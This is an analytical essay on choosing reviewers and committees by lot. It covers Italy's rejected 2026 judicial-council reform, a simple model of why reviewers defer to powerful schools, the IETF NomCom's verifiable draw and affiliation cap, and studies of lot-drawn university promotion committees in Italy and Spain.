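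David Ermini, a former vice-president of the council, said the plan humiliated the whole judiciary by treating it as unable to elect its own representatives. He added that the people drawn might all belong to one faction. Debora Serracchiani, an opposition member of parliament quoted by LaPresse (2025), called drawing lots "a no to democracy" and predicted that someone would next propose it for parliament and for meetings of flat owners. *Riforma della magistratura* (Di Bari, 2026) makes a similar argument on constitutional grounds, saying that the lot would break the chain of legitimacy established by the 1948 constitution.

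Palamara's reply on competence is fairly convincing because the state had already vetted everyone in the pool, though this is true of few technical fields. Ermini's worry about a one-faction council is less convincing, since a faction can also win an election, and with a draw it at least couldn't count on winning.

The lay third was more vulnerable. Verfassungsblog's *Neither What Italy Needed, Nor What it Deserved* (2026) points out that the reform did not fix the length of Parliament's list or guarantee the opposition a part in compiling it. If a majority had listed only as many names as there were seats, everyone on the list would have been selected.

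On 22 and 23 March 2026 voters rejected the reform, with 53.2 per cent against. Verfassungsblog's *No, Grazie* (2026) puts turnout at 55.7 per cent, while Il Sole 24 Ore's *Referendum, No victory with 54%* (2026) gives 58.9 per cent, a figure that probably excludes voters abroad.

The result is weak evidence of what Italians think of choosing magistrates by lot. The same ballot covered separate careers for judges and prosecutors, and it became partly a vote on Meloni. In polling by YouTrend, 61 per cent of No voters said they wanted to leave the constitution as it was.

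The council therefore continued to fill its seats by election. In October 2026 more than 9,000 magistrates could vote for the twenty seats reserved for them, according to Sky TG24's *Elezioni Csm, al via le votazioni per rinnovo membri* (2026). Afterwards the right-wing newspaper Secolo d'Italia wrote in *Il nuovo Csm* (2026) that the factions were more alive than ever.

Even if the reform had passed, the factions could have approached the new members the day after the draw. After one term, a magistrate would also have returned to a career in which later councils decided her promotions. She might therefore have hesitated to offend a large faction, even though she did not owe it her seat.

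### When membership is the wrong lever

A draw changes who reviews, but not the criteria, the agenda or the rewards. If a tender's scoring formula favours one bidder, drawn evaluators who apply it honestly will still choose that bidder.

The agenda can matter as much. Alex Zakaras, another advocate of sortition, would let a drawn chamber accept or reject laws but not amend them. Landa and Pevnick object that the elected legislature could get its way by proposing laws that the chamber finds only slightly better than the existing ones. Similarly, if a railway's old signals are failing and the panel may only accept or refuse a replacement, the supplier can hold back its best design and submit one that barely improves on them.

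The economists dal Maso, Rettore and Rocco (2015) make the argument about rewards in *Procedures vs. Incentives*, their study of promotions in Italian universities. In the years they studied, professors' pay depended on seniority, and the state funded universities with little or no regard to research. A department therefore gained little from hiring an outstanding scholar, who might also upset its comfortable arrangements. Outside examiners accepted a department's choice of whom to promote, fearing that it would otherwise retaliate when their own departments were hiring.

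Drawing outside examiners by lot instead of electing them did not remove that fear, and dal Maso and colleagues found that the hiring department's own examiner kept roughly the same influence. They would prefer to reward departments for their scientific standing, which would give departments a reason to make good appointments.

### What it costs to defy a powerful school

A simple model shows when this fear will survive a draw. Suppose a powerful school wants its candidate promoted, and a reviewer thinks another candidate is better. If she defies the school she gains b, the value she places on her own integrity. But one day she will come before a panel herself, with a promotion case or a grant proposal, and the school may then cost her c. The probability that the school can retaliate is p. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, converts a future loss into what it is worth to her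 today. Deference pays when

d × p × c > b

To illustrate with invented numbers, if b is 1, c is 10 and d is 0.9, she will defer whenever p is above one-ninth, or about 0.11.

We first assume that only the head of the school would punish her, and that he can do so only if he sits on the panel that judges her. If he has a permanent seat on a standing committee, p is 1 and the left-hand side of the formula is 9. If the profession draws five reviewers from a pool of 26, his chance of a seat is 5 in 26, or about 0.19. The left-hand side falls to about 1.7, which is still too high, so she defers. With five drawn from 200, it falls to about 0.23 and she votes as she thinks right. The turning point is a pool of 45.

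| Who can punish her | p | d × p × c | Does deference pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a permanent seat | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| One person in a pool of 26 | 0.19 | 1.7 | Yes |
| One person in a pool of 60 | 0.08 | 0.75 | No |
| One person in a pool of 200 | 0.025 | 0.23 | No |
| Any of five colleagues in a pool of 200 | 0.12 | 1.1 | Yes, just |
| The whole profession | near 1 | near 9 | Yes |

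The row with five colleagues rests on the assumption that any one of them could block her application. They make up only one-fortieth of the pool, but that is enough to make her defer again. A larger pool therefore helps against an individual with a grudge, but much less against a school of thought whose membership grows with the pool.

Repeated exposure has a similar effect. If she faced a new panel drawn from the 200 every year, and a single enemy could make her lose 10 each time he sat on it, her total expected losses would exceed 1 by the sixth year.

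Drawing panels by lot does little to protect a reviewer if the whole profession punishes defiance, because whoever sits on the next panel will hold it against her. Dal Maso and colleagues describe something close to this. A draw also does little against a supplier that punishes reviewers by refusing to hire them, since it doesn't need a seat on any panel to do that.

The model also works for favours, with c as the value of a favour the school will return only if she defers. It leaves out reviewers who sincerely agree with the school, and a draw will change the panel's votes in that case only if it replaces them with people who disagree.

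People who favour the draw can accept all of this, since in the model a draw lowers p, sometimes by enough to stop a reviewer deferring. Where the pool is too small for that, an organiser can try to change the other terms. In the pool of 26, the reviewer stops deferring if c falls below about 5.8, perhaps because applicants can appeal to a body outside the field. She also stops if b rises above about 1.7, which might happen if colleagues admired reviewers who resisted pressure.

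A secret vote lowers p. If the head of the school has only a 50% chance of identifying who defied him, p falls to about 0.1, the left-hand side falls to 0.87, and reviewers no longer gain by deferring. Secrecy fails when all five reviewers vote against the school, because the head can then tell from the result how each of them voted.

Protecting reviewers from retaliation conflicts with holding them accountable. If a railway publishes signed opinions so that outsiders can judge its reviewers, the supplier also learns whom to punish. The railway could publish the panel's reasons without the individual votes, but then outsiders could not tell which reviewers had judged badly.

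## How often a faction still wins the draw

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the names in its pool, their employers and the numbers that decide the draw. Anyone can therefore work out how often a few large firms are likely to win a majority of the seats.

The IETF has no formal membership or general election. Each year a nominating committee, the NomCom, picks one candidate for every open post in the IETF's leadership, and the people it picks then judge technical work. Most of these posts are on the Internet Architecture Board and the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards for publication. According to IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027* (2026), the current committee has seven seats to fill on the steering group, six on the board and one on a trust.

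*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, 2020) sets out the committee's basic rules. Only the ten volunteers drawn by lot vote on candidates. The president of the Internet Society, a related body, appoints a chair, who does not vote on candidates. The previous year's chair serves as an adviser and brings some knowledge of earlier rounds, which a drawn panel usually lacks. The steering group and the board each send a liaison, so sitting leaders can take part in discussions about their future colleagues, though not about their own seats. Other bodies must then confirm the choices. For example, a faction that won the draw would still need the board to approve its candidates for the steering group.

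### A draw that outsiders can repeat

According to the trade publication BTW Media, a member of the clergy drew the names from slips of paper for three years from 1993, and the chair's spouse drew them the next year. The committee now uses the method in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), which lets anyone repeat the calculation.

Under *Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023), volunteers qualify for the pool if they have attended three of the last five IETF meetings (in person or online), been chair or secretary of a working group within the past three years, or been a listed author or editor of at least two IETF documents in the past five years. Current members of the leadership bodies can't volunteer.

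According to the IETF's *NomCom 2026* (2026), the call for volunteers ran from 8 May to 30 June 2026, and the final list was due on 8 July. In the IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), the chair, Mankamana Mishra, named four public lotteries, in the United States, Europe, New Zealand and Western Australia. Their upcoming results would supply the seed, the random input to the calculation.

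Once the results were in, Mishra sorted each lottery's numbers and joined them into one string. A hash function, which scrambles any text into a very large number, combined that string with a counter to produce a new number for each draw. Mishra divided the first number by 168, the size of the pool, and added one to the remainder to get a position on the list. The result was 21, so Luis Contreras of Telefónica, who was twenty-first on the list, took the first seat. Mishra divided the next number by 167 because one name had been removed. IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) gives the whole calculation, so volunteers can check it themselves.

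The organiser has to fix the list before anyone knows the seed, because adding one name would change the divisions and could produce a different panel. In 2025 some of the planned lottery draws fell before the deadline for challenging the list, and after complaints the chair moved them all to later dates (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). Eastlake (2023), in a draft revision of his method under the same title, adds that the last source should be a major lottery, because someone with even slight influence over a weak final source could try out its possible values and push for the one that gave the panel they liked best. He also advises against share prices, which trading suspensions and mergers can make ambiguous.

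After the announcement, anyone in the community has at least a week to challenge the result. The chair has 48 hours to offer a resolution, and if the challenger rejects it, an arbiter makes the final decision. Nobody challenged the 2026 draw.

Eastlake also found a weakness in the long ranked list of substitutes that would let a railway replace people who decline. If the list is public, a person who has been drawn knows who will take her seat if she refuses it, and can in effect hand it to an ally. His draft would reshuffle the remaining names each time someone declined. The chair would commit to a secret number for the reshuffles before the draw, and so could not pick a convenient one later. Under this method the 2022 committee, drawn from a record 267 volunteers, would have needed three reshuffles.

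### Twenty per cent in 2003

None of these checks affects how many of a faction's members get seats by luck. Suppose a panel of n people comes from a pool of N, and F of those N belong to a faction. The chance that the faction gets exactly k seats is

P(k) = C(F, k) × C(N − F, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The top line counts the panels with exactly k members of the faction, and the bottom line counts all possible panels. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. To find the chance of a majority, add up P(k) for every k that gives one.

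In 2003 Richard Draves, who ran that year's draw, announced that he would not check where the volunteers worked because the new rules had not yet been approved. A participant who signed himself Mike objected furiously in *NomCom Volunteer List*. Of the 113 volunteers, 48 worked for Nokia (19), Cisco (16) or Nortel (13). Mike thought it would not be unusual for these three firms to take six of the ten seats.

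The formula supports him. With N = 113, F = 48 and n = 10, the three firms are most likely to get four seats, which happens 26 per cent of the time. They get exactly six seats 13 per cent of the time, seven 5 per cent, and eight or more 1.5 per cent. They therefore get six or more 20 per cent of the time, or one year in five.

That figure is the chance that the three firms' employees hold a majority, but they might not vote together. Nokia, Cisco and Nortel sold competing equipment, and their staff may have disagreed about who should lead the IETF. No single firm had much chance of a majority. The same formula gives Nokia's nineteen volunteers six or more seats about once in 700 draws.

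### What a cap of two changes

The current rules allow at most two people with the same affiliation on the ten-seat panel, so three firms can together hold six seats, a majority. Mike made the same complaint about the rules awaiting approval in 2003.

With the 2003 pool, the cap lowers the chance of a majority from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent. The three firms get six seats only if each has at least two names on the random list before the fifth outsider appears. The calculation assumes that the cap never excludes any of the other 65 volunteers.

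Six votes may not be enough anyway. Duke points out that the chair sets the committee's voting rule, which may require more than a simple majority. Seven of the ten members make a quorum, so he thinks seven working together could almost certainly get their way. With the cap, those seven would have to come from at least four firms.

In the 2026 draw, four of the first ten people on the list were from Huawei. Because of the cap, only the first two kept their seats. The chair skipped the other two, at numbers seven and nine, and another Huawei employee at number eleven. The last two places went to people from Nokia and Zscaler at numbers twelve and thirteen. The cap cut Huawei's seats from four to two, but it also gave Huawei's volunteers a smaller chance of serving than other people in the pool.

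A firm can still improve its odds by entering more people. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025) lists 192 volunteers, including 30 from Huawei, 20 from Cisco and 15 from Nokia. Nokia had roughly an 18 per cent chance of winning the maximum two seats, while Huawei had about a 48 per cent chance. The cap limits how many seats a firm can win, but firms still have a reason to recruit volunteers.

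Without a cap, those three firms would together have had about an 8 per cent chance of winning six or more seats in 2025, compared with 20 per cent for the leading three in 2003. The chance was lower mainly because they made up about a third of the pool instead of 42 per cent.

Duke also considered a deliberate attack on the committee, assuming 300 legitimate volunteers. Without a cap, an attacker would need 365 volunteers, or 55 per cent of the enlarged pool, for an even chance of six seats. With the cap, he calculates that three conspiring organisations would need 771 in total. That figure looks too high for the draw as the chair runs it. Under the test above, in which each firm needs two names drawn before the fifth outsider, 600 would give them a better than even chance. Either number would be hard to hide in a pool that has recently held fewer than 200 people, and Duke regards a sudden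 surge of unfamiliar volunteers as an early warning.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an affiliation. Kucherawy and colleagues say the IETF relies on participants' honour instead of a precise definition, and that the limit exists to avoid "the appearance of improper bias". According to BTW Media, the 2025 chair treated subsidiaries as part of their parent company but found entries such as "independent" hard to assess. If a member changes jobs during the term and the committee then has three people from one firm, that is not grounds for removing anyone.

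The cap does not cover friendships or private business ties. *Composition and Comportment of the IETF Nominating Committee* (Knodel, 2026) proposes that members disclose such ties to the chair and withdraw from discussing the candidate concerned. The draft would also extend the skipping rule to gender, so that the ten members could not all be of one gender if the pool allowed a mixed panel.

### Five reviewers from a pool of twenty-six

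Many technical fields have far fewer qualified people than the IETF. Suppose a university discipline draws a panel of five from 26 professors, and eight of the 26 belong to one school of thought. There are C(26, 5) = 65,780 possible panels. The number with exactly three members of the school is C(8, 3) × C(18, 2), or 56 × 153 = 8,568. The rest of the distribution works the same way:

| Seats for the school | Possible panels | Chance |
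|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,568 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 24,480 | 37.2% |
| 2 | 22,848 | 34.7% |
| 3 | 8,568 | 13.0% |
| 4 | 1,260 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 0.1% |

The school gets a majority of three or more seats in 15 per cent of draws. If three votes are enough to promote someone, it can promote its own candidate without help in those draws.

Suppose promotion instead requires four votes out of five, as Italy has required in its national review of professors. The school can then promote a favourite on its own in only 2 per cent of draws. But any two members can block a candidate, and the school has at least two seats in 50 per cent of draws. The higher threshold makes it much harder for the school to promote a weak ally but much easier to block a strong rival. A university that fears favouritism might accept this, but one worried about a dominant school shutting out newcomers probably shouldn't.

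A cap of two seats leaves the school's chance of blocking unchanged, at just under 50 per cent, because two seats are enough to block. A cap of one would prevent the school from blocking alone, but the organiser would have to identify its members. That is harder than reading an employer's name from a form, and the members have good reason to deny that they belong.

A larger panel makes a majority for the school less likely. With eleven members drawn from the same 26, the school would win six or more seats only 3 per cent of the time, although each review would need almost half the field. A larger pool does not help if the school grows with it. In a pool of 260 with eighty members of the school, its chance of a majority on a panel of five is about 17 per cent, slightly higher than for a panel of five drawn from the 26.

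### Getting into the pool

These calculations all take the list of eligible reviewers as given, but the rule that decides who is eligible can change the odds a great deal. If the supplier employs twenty of the railway's sixty engineers, an uncapped draw of five gives the supplier's staff a majority 20 per cent of the time. If the rule cuts the pool to thirty and keeps all twenty supplier employees, the figure rises to 81 per cent.

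The IETF's eligibility rules favour people who can spend time on its work. Until the pandemic, attendance meant going to meetings in person, and Duke says the expense served as a sign of commitment. Online meetings in 2020 and 2021 forced a change, because the old rule would eventually have left nobody eligible. Logging in to one session at each of three meetings is now enough. This makes it cheaper for a firm to create eligible volunteers, but it also brings in more legitimate ones, who make the committee harder to capture. People can also qualify if they already hold a position of trust or have steered documents to publication.

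Serving also takes time. In the call for volunteers, Mishra (2026) describes work from July to November, including interviews with candidates and calls between meetings. An engineer whose employer counts this as part of her job can agree more easily than a consultant who loses income. BTW Media cites a 2021 IETF survey in which 30 per cent of respondents said their job required them to take part and 48 per cent said it allowed them to. The survey covered the whole community, so it doesn't show how many NomCom volunteers had such support, but it suggests employers strongly influence who becomes eligible, even though members formally serve as individuals.

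People who want one of the posts the NomCom is filling that year may also stay out of the pool, because its members cannot be candidates for those posts. The call for volunteers lists the open posts so that people can choose between volunteering and being a candidate. A grant agency or university could copy the rule by barring panel members from applying in the round they judge.

The pool has grown from around fifty people in the early years, but not steadily. IETF's *Updated List of volunteers for the 2020-2021 NomCom* (2020) has 143 names. The pool had 267 in 2022, 192 in 2025 and 168 in 2026. Nobody publishes how many eligible people did not volunteer, so it is hard to tell whether the recent fall reflects a shrinking community or less willingness to serve. BTW Media recommends that the IETF publish totals for each route to eligibility and ask non-volunteers for their reasons.

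### When the people drawn choose someone else

The French Third Republic drew lots to sort about 580 deputies into eleven groups, which then chose the budget committee. A party could therefore win seats through votes within the groups as well as through luck in the draw.

In a direct draw, a party with a fifth of the deputies gets a fifth of the seats on average. Under this arrangement, where groups of about 53 each choose by majority vote, the same party will almost never control a group and may get nothing. A bloc with 57 per cent of the chamber would have a majority in more than four groups out of five, and could take nearly all the seats if it voted together.

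The centrist Radicals and Radical-Socialists held about 57 per cent of the chamber in 1910, which may help explain why centrists did well under the lottery. But they were too loosely organised to act as a single bloc, and nobody recorded how the groups reached their choices. Cirone and Van Coppenolle suggest that a centrist could more easily win support from a mixed group of colleagues. Landowners and owners of capital, by contrast, made up 10 to 30 per cent of the chamber but on average less than 10 per cent of the committee.

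The lot also kept party leaders from promising seats as a reward for loyalty, because neither the leader nor the deputy knew which colleagues would be in the deputy's group. Some deputies complained that the system wasted talent, because several people with the same expertise might land in one group with only three places. The socialist leader Jean Jaurès wanted guaranteed representation for every party.

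In 1910 the chamber voted 300 to 196 against an attempt to keep the lot. Conservatives, Progressives and Socialists were much more likely than the centrists to vote for abolition. Cirone and Van Coppenolle attribute this to those parties' cohesion, but the prospect of more seats may explain as much of it. The new system gave each party seats in proportion to its size, so smaller parties that had done badly in the random groups stood to gain whether or not they were cohesive.

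Each party then filled its seats from its own list. Wealthy deputies regained seats, while centrists and deputies who had switched parties before the reform lost them. The result for party-switchers is weaker in the strictest version of the test, and the comparison covers only one term before the reform and one after. Still, it is consistent with party leaders starting to use committee seats to reward loyalty once they could assign them.

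Parties can sometimes get round a random draw without abolishing it. The German Reichstag, founded in 1871, divided its members by lot into groups that appointed committees. Cirone and Van Coppenolle report that the parties began informally influencing the groups' choices almost at once, and by 1893 they had replaced the system with proportional shares. Random grouping did not stop members from taking party instructions when they voted.

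The NomCom faces the same danger, because its ten members also choose other people after the draw. Its rules keep deliberations confidential and treat lobbying or campaigning by candidates as unacceptable. Confidentiality makes it harder for an employer to check how its employee voted, but it also keeps outsiders from learning whether members from the same firm voted together.

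## What changed when Italian and Spanish university committees were drawn by lot

In 2008 Italy stopped electing most of the examiners who judged university promotions and began drawing them by lot. Because the same professors did the same job under both rules, this is the closest thing to a direct test of a drawn panel. Spain drew its examiners by lot from 2002 to 2006. Nobody has compared the Spanish draw with an election, but the records show what happened when a candidate's supervisor or colleague was drawn for the committee.

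### How departments arranged the result

From 1999, an Italian department with a vacancy ran its own competition. It appointed one of the five examiners, usually a member of its own staff, and professors in the field elected the other four from across the country. The committee could declare up to three candidates qualified, a limit later reduced to two. The department could then hire one of them or nobody, and any other university could hire the rest without a new competition.

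The spare qualification was useful for bargaining. Suppose a chemistry department in Padua wants to promote one of its assistant professors. Its examiner can promise a professor from Rome that if she supports Padua's candidate for the first qualification, the second will go to her former student, whom Rome can then hire. Dal Maso and colleagues call this "horse-trading". The favour could also be returned later. Checchi, De Poli and Rettore (2017), in *Does random selection of commissioners improve the quality of selected candidates?*, point out that examiners got no direct reward for serving. Many stood for election because the hiring department had promised to return the favour when they had a vacancy of their own.

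Italy had combined lots with elections before, in the national competitions of the 1990s. For full professorships, professors in the field elected three times as many people as the committee had seats, and the ministry drew the committee from them. For associate professorships, the ministry drew names first, and then the professors voted. According to Checchi and colleagues, the rival wings of a discipline still spent a great deal of time on alliances, because each feared that another would take every seat.

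### Four names out of twelve

Under the decree of November 2008, the professors in each field elected twelve people and the ministry drew four of them by lot. The department still appointed the fifth examiner. The new rule applied to the competitions opened that year, which finished between 2009 and 2011.

Even after winning a place on the list, a professor who promised Padua her vote now had only a one-in-three chance of being able to cast it. This seriously hindered private deals between two people, but it hindered large alliances less. If six of the twelve elected names are friendly to the department, at least two of them will be among the four drawn 73 per cent of the time, which gives the department a majority of the five-member committee once it adds its own examiner. However, committees usually wanted at least four of the five members to agree, and the department would have that many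 friends only 27 per cent of the time.

In fields too small to elect twelve people, all the full professors went into the pool, and the ministry added others from related fields. At least 74 of the 371 fields were this small. Larger fields also ran short when they held several competitions, because nobody could serve twice in a year. In the sample that Checchi and colleagues studied, nearly half of the drawn committees came from a pool that nobody had elected.

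### What a connection was worth

Checchi and colleagues collected the final reports of 664 competitions at four large universities, in Padua, Milan, Rome and Naples. Elected examiners judged 411 of them, and examiners drawn by lot judged 253. The researchers looked at two kinds of candidates with links: insiders, who already held a post at the university with the vacancy, and connected outsiders, who came from the same university as one of the four external examiners.

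They also recorded each candidate's h-index, the largest number n for which a researcher has n papers with at least n citations each. They compared candidates within the same competition, so that differences between fields or years would not distort the result, and adjusted for age and sex. The table shows the change in a candidate's chance of qualifying, where 0.19 means 19 percentage points. "Citation fields" are those where research is usually assessed by counting citations, such as physics and medicine. The other fields include law, economics and the humanities.

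| Posts | Tie to an external examiner: before, after | Insider: before, after | One standard deviation of h-index: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associate, citation fields | 0.19, 0.04 | 0.35, 0.22 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Associate, other fields | 0.29, 0.19 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.04, 0.01 |
| Full, citation fields | 0.15, 0.06 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Full, other fields | 0.19, 0.09 | 0.52, 0.32 | 0.02, −0.01 |

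A tie to an external examiner became less valuable everywhere, and in the first row it lost most of its value. Before the reform, such an examiner might have stood for election because a colleague was applying. An examiner chosen by lot who has a colleague among the candidates is on the committee partly by chance, and has had less time to arrange anything.

Insiders' share of successful candidates barely changed after committees were drawn by lot. It went from 50 to 49 per cent for associate professors and from 54 to 53 per cent for full professors, or about one of the two qualifications on offer in each competition. Checchi and colleagues call the reform "a complete failure" in this respect.

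Research record hardly mattered under either system. Its influence increased only for full professors in citation fields, and the increase was small. An h-index one standard deviation higher (about 12 points in medicine, a big difference between two candidates) raised the chance of success by 7 percentage points. The increase may be overstated, because the researchers looked up everyone's h-index in 2014, and their own check suggests that the figures were less accurate for the older competitions. That would make research look less important in those years than it was. The abstract of the published version, *Does Random Selection of Selectors Improve the Quality of Selected Candidates?* (Checchi, De Poli and Rettore, 2018), describes the impact of research record as "minimal both before and after the reform".

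### Twice as many applicants

The before and after columns are not directly comparable. After the reform, the average number of applicants per competition rose from 9.6 to 18.7 for associate posts and from 8.8 to 16.1 for full professorships. Committees could still qualify only two people, so the average applicant's chance fell by nearly half. Any advantage measured in percentage points would probably have shrunk too, even if examiners had behaved exactly as before.

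The study's totals imply that insiders' success rate rose relative to outsiders' under drawn committees, even though the insider coefficients fell in all four rows. By those totals, 43 per cent of insiders and 12 per cent of outsiders qualified for associate posts under elected committees, against 27 and 6 per cent under drawn ones. Insiders went from about three and a half times as likely as outsiders to qualify to more than four times as likely. For full professorships, the ratio rose from just under four to five and a half. These ratios probably exaggerate the insiders' gain, since some of the extra outsiders may have been weak candidates trying their luck, but they don't show insiders losing ground.

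A rough version of the same test can be applied to the ties. For associate posts in citation fields, the value of a tie fell by four-fifths while the average chance of success fell by about half, so the extra applicants cannot easily explain the whole drop. In the other fields, the value of a tie fell by only a third while the average chance again halved, so a tie in those fields may have been worth as much as before, relative to an unconnected candidate's chances.

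The candidates' behaviour supports this reading. About half the applicants for associate posts withdrew before the end, both before and after the reform, which makes the two periods easier to compare here. Before the reform, a tie to an external examiner made an applicant in a citation field 19 percentage points less likely to withdraw. After it, the effect was only 7 points. In other fields, the effect was 18 points before and 17 after. Insiders were about 30 points less likely to withdraw throughout. Applicants seem to have concluded that connections to external examiners no longer mattered much in physics or medicine, but still mattered in law.

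The reason so many more people applied is less clear. Checchi and colleagues suggest that outsiders who had thought the results were fixed may have decided to try. But the four universities held few competitions in 2006 and none in 2007, so a backlog of candidates had also built up.

The study also has no control group, because the whole country changed its rules at once. Besides introducing the draw, the reform replaced the two associate professors on committees for associate posts with full professors. From 2009 the government also let universities replace no more than a fifth of the staff who retired. Both of these changes could have affected who got promoted.

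Within the reform, some committees were drawn from an elected list and others from a whole field. In all four groups, the insider's advantage was smaller when the committee was drawn from the whole field. For associate posts in citation fields, it was 16 points instead of 29. Perhaps departments got their friends onto the elected lists, and drawing from everyone made that harder. The evidence is thin, because one group contains only six competitions with an elected list and the fields that skipped the election were mostly small. In three of the four groups, ties to external examiners also helped candidates more when the draw was from the whole field, perhaps because people in a small field know one another well.

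### The seat that nobody drew

Dal Maso and colleagues approached the reform from the department's side, using almost 500 competitions held by Italian schools of economics, including posts in law, management and statistics. They wanted to know how much the department's own examiner influenced the outcome, which nobody could observe directly. Their method starts from the assumption that each side wants a candidate like itself. If D is the average h-index in the department, E is the average among the four external examiners and w is the internal examiner's weight, the committee will settle on a candidate with an h-index of about

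w × D + (1 − w) × E

Suppose the department's average h-index is 2 and the external examiners' average is 7. If all five examiners counted equally, w would be 0.2 and the successful candidate would have an h-index of about 6. If the committee instead chooses someone with an h-index of 3, w is 0.8 and the department has largely decided the outcome.

Under elected committees, one examiner out of five had about as much influence as the other four together. That examiner's weight was 0.46 when the committee could qualify one candidate. When it could qualify two, the method gave only a range, from 0.53 to 0.61.

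The draw did not change this weight by a statistically significant amount, but that doesn't show it had no effect. The range for two qualifications widened to between 0.35 and 0.63, and dal Maso and colleagues accept that the weight may have fallen. The estimate for one qualification dropped from 0.46 to 0.30, but there were only thirteen such competitions after the reform. Even the lowest of these figures is well above 0.2.

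A candidate might also resemble the department for innocent reasons, such as people applying to places at their own level. Dal Maso and colleagues answer that a department choosing freely among such applicants would have hired the better of the two who qualified, but the one hired had the higher h-index in only a third of cases. This is reasonable, although an h-index doesn't measure how useful a candidate would be to the department as a teacher.

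Their data contain one hint that departments did lose some control. When two candidates qualified in a competition, the department refused to hire either in 9 per cent of cases under elected committees and 15 per cent under drawn ones, usually because neither suited the post. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if drawn examiners were slightly more willing to qualify people the department did not want.

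*The determinants of academic career advancement* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Rosati, 2015) examined 287 competitions for associate posts in the sciences at twelve universities, all held after the reform. The best predictor of success was the number of years a candidate had spent at the same university as the committee's president, the one member the university had appointed. Having done research with the president also helped. The same links to the four members drawn by lot mattered less. Scientific merit was not the main factor. An earlier study by the same researchers, covering all of that year's associate competitions, found that 29 per cent of the winners were less productive than the median for their field over the next three years.

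Checchi and colleagues found that connections lost value after the reform, while dal Maso and colleagues found no clear change. The results differ because the two evaluations measured different halves of the old bargain. In the Padua example, the department got the first qualification for its own candidate and the examiner from Rome got the second for hers. The draw made the second half hard to arrange, because nobody knew in advance that an examiner from Rome would be on the committee. It did not affect the first half, since Padua still had its own examiner on the committee and the drawn examiners still had reason to fear retaliation.

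The choice of fields probably also matters, because schools of economics hire mostly in the fields where Checchi and colleagues found the smaller change for associate posts.

### Spain draws all seven

In the 1990s, Spanish universities filled 93 per cent of their tenured posts with internal candidates. In 2002 the government introduced a national examination that everyone seeking an associate or full professorship had to pass. After applications closed, ministry officials drew all seven examiners from a drum containing one ball for each eligible professor in the discipline, with no seat reserved for the department. Eligibility required a minimum research record, which about 80 per cent of full professors and 70 per cent of associate professors had.

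*The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) uses the random draw as an experiment. When two candidates each have a former supervisor among the eligible examiners, the draw may pick one supervisor and not the other. Across 967 examinations and more than 30,000 applications, any difference in success between such candidates must come from the supervisor's presence, because chance alone decided who had it. This avoids a problem in most studies of academic patronage, where well-connected candidates may be better candidates.

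About 11 per cent of candidates passed. Having a supervisor or co-author drawn for the committee raised a candidate's chance by 9 percentage points, or 78 per cent. A colleague from the same university raised it by 4 points, or 35 per cent, and a weak tie, such as an examiner who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, raised it by 2 points, or 19 per cent. Being one standard deviation above average on every measure of research (publications, citations, students supervised and thesis committees served on) raised it by about 7 points, so having a supervisor drawn helped at least as much.

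The figure for colleagues is close to the one for Italian citation fields after the reform, when a tie to an external examiner raised a candidate's chance of success by 4 points and about a tenth of associate candidates succeeded. One explanation is that ordinary partiality adds roughly 4 points when a colleague is drawn by chance, and that the other 15 points in Italy before 2008 came from prior arrangement. The comparison is loose because the two systems differed in many ways, and it does not fit law and the humanities in Italy, where a tie still added 19 points.

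The law required examiners with a very close personal connection to a candidate to stand aside, but hardly any did. Of the 832 professors drawn by lot to judge their own doctoral students, 22 resigned, which is about the overall resignation rate for examiners.

Close ties between candidates and committee members were also common, because the pools were small. Spain had about 8,000 eligible full professors in 174 disciplines, an average of about 46 in each. If a candidate has three close associates among 46 people, a committee of seven drawn by lot has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one. Among candidates for full professorships, 13 per cent faced a supervisor or co-author, and 28 per cent faced another colleague from their own university. Close ties were more frequent in the smaller disciplines, where having a supervisor or co-author on the committee also helped candidates more.

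The lottery favored big departments without any manipulation. Candidates whose universities had many eligible examiners could expect 0.65 colleagues on the committee, about eight times as many as other candidates. Each colleague helped them less than a colleague helped other candidates, but their overall advantage was still larger.

The École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales, a graduate school in Paris, offers a similar experiment over a longer period. According to Checchi and colleagues, a randomly selected committee of the school's members drew up the shortlists for new posts between 1960 and 2005. In *The chance of influence* (2016), Olivier Godechot used these random draws to measure how much a candidate gained when his or her supervisor was drawn for the committee, compared with an otherwise identical candidate whose supervisor was not.

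### Favours or information

An examiner who supports a former student may be doing her a favour. He may also know something the others don't, such as that she did most of the work on a joint paper or has three good articles nearly finished. In that case, a rule that removed him would make the decision worse.

Zinovyeva and Bagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at what successful candidates published over the next five years. Candidates promoted with a friend on the committee should do better than expected if examiners use private knowledge to pick out hidden talent, and worse if examiners lower their standards for friends.

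Successful candidates' later records varied with how closely they were tied to the committee. Those who passed with a supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker records than other successful candidates, both beforehand and five years later. Those who passed with a weak tie did somewhat better afterwards. For associate professors the difference was substantial, at a quarter of a standard deviation. This makes sense, because committee members' knowledge of a candidate should count most early in a career, when there is little on paper to judge.

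A supervisor may know about qualities that don't show up in publications, such as patience with students or willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this but doubt that it can explain so large an advantage, particularly since eligible examiners said in a survey that publications in indexed journals mattered most. In the abstract of the published article, *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015), they also write that bias outweighs information for advisers, colleagues and co-authors, while weaker links "may improve the efficiency of the selection process".

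Later output is an awkward test, though, because promotion can change how much people publish, perhaps differently for those with powerful friends. The test also shows only which effect is larger, and both may be at work.

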